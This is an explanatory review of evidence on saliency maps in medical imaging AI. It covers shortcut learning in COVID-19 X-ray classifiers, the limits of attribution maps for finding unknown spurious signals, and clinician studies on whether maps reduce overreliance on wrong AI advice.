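*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examines classifiers whose training data made shortcuts easy to learn. Several published classifiers had been trained on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues copied this design with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their classifiers did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

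Their maps, made with expected gradients, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the shoulders, and the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. The style of these letters differed between the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested these suspicions by editing the images. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the negative image's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63, dividing them by about 280. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the upper corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones, also raised the odds sharply.

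This study also shows that validation at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data as well, so a classifier could use position and still pass part of the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should examine what a classifier relies on before hospitals use it. Their evidence supports this, although the convincing evidence came from the edited images, and the maps mainly suggested what to edit.

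### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Side markers and source tags are easy to recognise once a map points at them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps also work when the engineer doesn't know what to look for. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in a single class of the training images. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

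On hand X-rays with the tag, the maps of models that relied on it had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, to an ideal map with all its relevance on the tag, where 1 means identical. But the maps of normal models, which did not use the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. On photographs of dogs, the plain gradient scored higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). An engineer relying on these maps could therefore blame a tag that had no effect on the decision.

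All the attribution methods had trouble with the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. A blur has no shape, and when a map marks the background, viewers can't tell from it that sharpness matters. The problem is realistic, since *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative cases in a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays.

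If an engineer has only images without the planted signal, a map has nothing suspicious to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that maps can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects but are unreliable for finding unknown ones. In their trial with 200 people, even participants warned about possible shortcuts did not reject the faulty models when shown SmoothGrad maps.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. In one of their examples, maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the test for known shortcuts. Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to tell from a map whether the model being explained used a shortcut. For each kind of shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for testing.

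With maps from integrated gradients, the second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple drawn shapes and at least 98% of the time on another. On the second set, it was almost as accurate for images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to other classes, though people could see nothing unusual in the maps for those images.

So maps can contain traces of a shortcut that viewers miss. However, the second classifier learned from 140 models that Cardozo and colleagues had already labeled as faulty or sound. An engineer with one model and an unknown shortcut has no such training set, and real X-rays vary far more than drawn shapes. *RoentMod* (2025) instead uses a generative model to edit chest X-rays, partly because finding shortcuts with saliency maps requires experts to review many maps.

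### Auditing a model and clearing one decision

An audit of many maps can succeed even if most of them are uninformative. Suppose a classifier uses the source tag whenever it is present, 200 of 1,000 horse pictures have the tag, and the map clearly marks it in a third of those. The auditor gets about 67 maps with the same corner highlighted, which is hard to overlook. Someone who checks a single randomly chosen picture has only about a 7% chance of seeing the tag marked.

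That person would also learn little about the picture. In this collection, photographs with a tag in the corner did show horses, so rejecting decisions with implausible maps would have meant rejecting correct ones. In a collection where car pictures also had tags, the same map would be a good reason to doubt the decision. As with enrichment in Hanoi, the relation between the map and correctness depends on where the classifier is used, and a single map does not show that.

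An auditor only has to show that a model has a fault, so one confirmed shortcut is enough to send it back for repair. A reviewer who clears a decision has to rule out every kind of error, including a false alarm in which the model relied on the right region. The auditor can also test a suspicion on labelled pictures, while the reviewer usually has to decide from the one case.

An audit that finds only plausible maps is weaker evidence than one that finds a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared methods for training image classifiers, including some that directly push the explanation towards the object in the foreground. The methods that most improved the models' behaviour did not necessarily produce the most plausible maps. The comparison used the version of each model that was most accurate in a robustness test, so other versions might have had more plausible maps. Still,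 a developer who selects models by the plausibility of their maps may pass over a more robust one.

Once an audit has confirmed a shortcut, its result can help reviewers assess individual decisions. A reviewer who knows that the classifier responds to source tags can look for a tag in the photograph without a map.

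## How people decide when they are shown a map

A map that exposes a wrong decision prevents harm only if a reviewer notices the problem in time and overrules the classifier. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. Researchers have run dozens of experiments with human readers, mostly doctors, but we can't tell from many of these experiments whether a map increased or reduced overreliance.

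### Measuring overreliance

To measure the effect of a map, a study needs people to judge comparable cases in three conditions: without AI, with the AI's answer alone, and with the answer and a map. Some of the AI's answers must also be wrong. In the invented results below, doctors answer yes or no about 100 scans, and the AI is wrong about 20 of them.

| Condition | Doctors right where the AI is right (80 scans) | Doctors right where the AI is wrong (20 scans) | Total |
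|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| AI alone | 74 | 5 | 79 |
| AI with map A | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| AI with map B | 73 | 10 | 83 |

Map A slightly raises the total, but the doctors accept 18 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 15. With map B, they accept 10. A study that included only right answers would rank map A above map B. A study without the AI-alone condition would attribute a ten-point gain to map A, although nine of those points came from the AI's answer. A study also needs a condition without AI, because doctors working alone already get 8 of those 20 scans wrong.

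Favourable results often come from studies that lack one of these elements. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so agreeing with it was never a mistake. Average accuracy can also mislead when the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, because anything that persuades them to copy it will raise their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone beat both the person and the team.

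Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) object to judging reliance by how each case turns out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it errs. They would call reliance appropriate when people follow whichever is more likely to be right. That standard is better for judging a doctor, but a map is supposed to help in the cases where the AI errs, so the right way to test it is still to count the wrong answers that people accept.

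In an early and encouraging experiment from their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the students said they trusted the model. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. But a doctor with one patient has a harder task, because the students had studied machine learning, the shortcut was easy to recognise, and they were judging a model from several examples.

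### When the map shows the wrong reason

Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians that harder task in 2023. In their experiment, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing each patient's respiratory failure. According to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*, they saw two cases without AI and then six with it, three of them with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the X-rays.

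Without the AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points. The figure for the biased model with maps comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | about −9 |

The biased model's maps clearly showed the problem, highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. If clinicians had noticed this and ignored the model's advice, their accuracy would have returned to about 73%. It recovered by only about two percentage points, and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the map highlighted the bones.

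This is the most direct evidence against the fourth premise, since the map was implausible and the decision was wrong, as the argument for maps requires. The evidence is limited because the participants were not specialists in reading X-rays, and three cases gave them little chance to learn how a biased model behaves. Jabbour argues that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys, which suggests that training might help. Still, the participants are the sort of people who would use such a tool on a hospital ward.

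In a smaller experiment, maps may have made people less confident when the AI was wrong, but they did not improve their decisions. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces. Each geneticist classified a photograph alone and then again with the AI's probabilities. Thirteen of them also saw DeepLIFT maps and scores for the relevance of the eyes, nose and mouth. When the AI was wrong, about 21 more answers per 100 changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, both with and without maps. Confidence in these cases fell by 0.15 on a five-point scale with maps and by 0.06 without, but with groups this small, that difference could easily be chance.

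### What the map adds to the AI's answer

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. Thirty-seven of the studies used attribution maps. Most were small, with a median of ten participants, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

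Of 34 studies that measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported an improvement with explanations, but this count is misleading. In one of the 23, by Jin and colleagues (2024), most of the improvement came before the neurosurgeons saw the explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The last increase, about 7 of 875 readings, was not statistically significant and may partly be due to seeing the same scan a third time. Of the changes the neurosurgeons made to their decisions because of the explanation, 31% were wrong.

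Other controlled studies in the review had similar results. Sixteen orthopaedists did no better when researchers added coloured saliency maps to AI predictions. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, adding more detail to the explanation lowered accuracy compared with the AI's output alone. In a larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical attributes, didn't reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main count because people had designed the explanations by hand. The result is still relevant because even explanations free of software errors didn't help.

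Evidence from real clinics is scarce and mixed. Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians a classifier with Grad-CAM maps while they were treating patients with suspected COVID-19. According to the review, the physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. In another study at three centres, doctors using a real-time explainable system graded narrowed neck arteries significantly better. When a tool combines predictions with maps, we cannot tell from its success or failure what the maps contributed.

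The strongest favourable result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, some with a black-box AI and others with an explainable one. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for images with and without disease, was 79.1% with the black box and 83.8% with explanations (95% confidence interval for the gain: 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms, which fell from roughly 32% to 23% of the healthy images. The benefit is real and the comparison isolates the effect of the explanations, but an average over all the images doesn't show how the radiologists responded to wrong advice.

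Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, also report a gain. Eight professionals marked brief disturbances of sleep in overnight recordings. When they scored the recordings themselves first and then used the AI as a check, their median performance on individual events was about 30% better with a transparent version than with a black-box version. However, the transparent version included confidence scores as well as DeepLIFT maps, and either could have produced the gain. The researchers also measured performance against the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so scorers who copied the AI would have done well. Transparent assistance took longer, which matters if reviewers must see the problem in time.

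*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used an AI that was right about only 12 of 21 sets of limb X-rays. Ninety-four radiographers and students each examined three sets, looking at a Grad-CAM map before they saw the AI's diagnosis. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, nor for students looking at images with a fracture or other abnormality. Trust in the AI fell over the course of the study. The participants apparently realised that the system was unreliable, but this didn't help them identify which of its answers to reject.

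### What people report and what they do

Doctors often like maps. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 24 of 33 studies that measured trust reported an increase, and 20 of 22 found that clinicians considered explanations useful. But only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made people less likely to accept wrong outputs, and of those, two found an improvement and two found harm.

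Greater trust is not an improvement in itself. A map that raises a doctor's trust in right and wrong answers equally has the effect of map A in the invented example. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, the physicians saw the patient's history, the X-ray and a correct or incorrect diagnosis from a simulated AI, which they could accept, modify or reject. The diagnosis came with either a local explanation (a box around the suspicious area) or a "global" one (here, similar images from earlier patients).

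Physicians trusted the advice more when it came with a box than with the other type of explanation, whether or not the advice was correct. The type of explanation also affected their diagnostic performance, but it had no detectable effect on how confident they felt or how useful they found the AI. Asking them about either would therefore not have revealed the influence. The study didn't include advice without an explanation, so it can't show what either type adds. The boxes were also simulated, not computed from a classifier.

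Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eye movements as they used AI advice that came with explanations. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. When 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of AI output, they often overestimated how well they understood it.

Reported preferences don't always favour maps either. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from pituitary surgery with five kinds of additional information. Saliency maps got the lowest average rating, 3.62 out of 5, and maps of the AI's certainty got the highest, 4.18. The displays were mock-ups and nobody made a surgical decision, so the survey did not measure safety. But the surgeons' preference fits the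 chest X-ray results in the previous section, where a classifier's confidence was a better sign of correctness than its map.

A review can also misreport users' opinions. Ud Din and colleagues describe the geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' study as highly satisfied with the saliency-based tool. Sümer and colleagues write that users viewed the AI's support positively but "approached XAI with skepticism", where XAI means the explanations.

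### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld argue that these results are disappointing because an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path might take minutes, but anyone can follow the drawn line in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. If people can recognise every correct answer and solve the remaining cases themselves, the accuracy of the team is

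a + (1 − a)·h

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy when working alone. An AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. With verifiable answers, then, even a poor AI can help. Fok and Weld call this complementary performance, meaning that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and it wasn't clear that the explanations were the cause, because showing the AI's answer and confidence had the same effect. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, using studies whose results were already published. The evidence would be stronger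 if they had classified the explanations before anyone knew the results.

Highlighting part of a text can be enough to confirm an answer in some tasks but not in others. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may call the film terrible in the next paragraph.

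This suggests that saliency maps should help most when the evidence is visible but hard to find. A radiologist who sees a mark over a possible lung lesion can inspect that spot, which may be why explanations helped in the lung-lesion experiment. But to diagnose the cause of respiratory failure, doctors combine the X-ray with the patient's history and laboratory tests, and a bright patch over the lung doesn't help with most of that work. If the AI reports that nothing is wrong, there may be no particular spot to check, so the radiologist has to search the whole image.

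Even when the map marks a small area, experts may disagree about what is there. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, asked 36 radiologists to describe the areas that maps highlighted on 20 lung scans. The radiologists agreed on the basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only 5 of 41 areas. On the three benign scans that the AI had called malignant, they used words associated with cancer, such as "spiculated" and "lobulated", more often than on the benign scans it had classified correctly. The highlighted tissue looked suspicious to the radiologists too, so examining it gave them little reason to overrule the AI.

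A map is easier to recognise as wrong when, for example, it marks an artefact outside the lung. But wrong decisions often come with plausible maps, and right ones with implausible maps (see the previous section). Fok and Weld add that a doctor who distrusts the map still has to work out the diagnosis from scratch.

Their argument is also awkward for attribution methods, because a map that helps by pointing to a place worth checking doesn't have to be faithful to the classifier. A separate program that draws boxes around possible lesions could help just as much, and Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. The lung-lesion result therefore supports marking suspicious areas, but it is weaker evidence that radiologists benefit from knowing what the classifier relied on.

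### Whether another format would work better

Ud Din and colleagues blame the type of explanation. They argue that heat maps encourage passive viewing, while counterfactuals, similar cases and contrasting evidence make doctors compare alternatives. This is plausible, and the review's only two positive safety results came from formats that prompt such comparison.

In an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust matched the AI's correctness better than when they saw a single prediction. In another experiment led by Cabitza (2024), 16 readers saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both experiments are small and share several researchers, so an independent group should repeat them before hospitals rely on the results.

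The evidence for counterfactual images comes from a larger study but is less relevant to doctors. Mertes and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 118 people to see LIME maps, LRP maps or images that a generative model had altered to reverse the AI's prediction. The participants were not medical experts, although the review includes them in its total of 861 clinicians. Those who saw the altered images scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but this doesn't show that they caught more errors.

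Explanations based on medical concepts, such as anatomical landmarks, also have some support. In one study, radiologists gave attribution maps for prostate scans poor ratings. In another, seven radiologists found that an interactive, concept-based system helped them score lesions. The studies differed in more than the type of explanation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Other results conflict with the idea that examples are safer. In a study of six clinicians, concept scores and prototypes raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Prototypes are an example-based method, although the review discusses this result under attribution maps. Neurosurgeons in the study by Khan and colleagues rated similar images at 3.68, barely above saliency maps. In the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, as summarised by Kraft and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate with boxes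 than with examples from earlier patients.

Timing may matter as much as format. People who see the AI's answer first can become anchored to it, and an explanation gives them another reason to keep it. Some designers therefore use "cognitive forcing", which makes people stop and think, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Kraft and colleagues' sleep scorers did something similar when they used the AI as a later check, and transparency helped them most then. Yet most of them preferred having the AI's help from the start, because it was faster.
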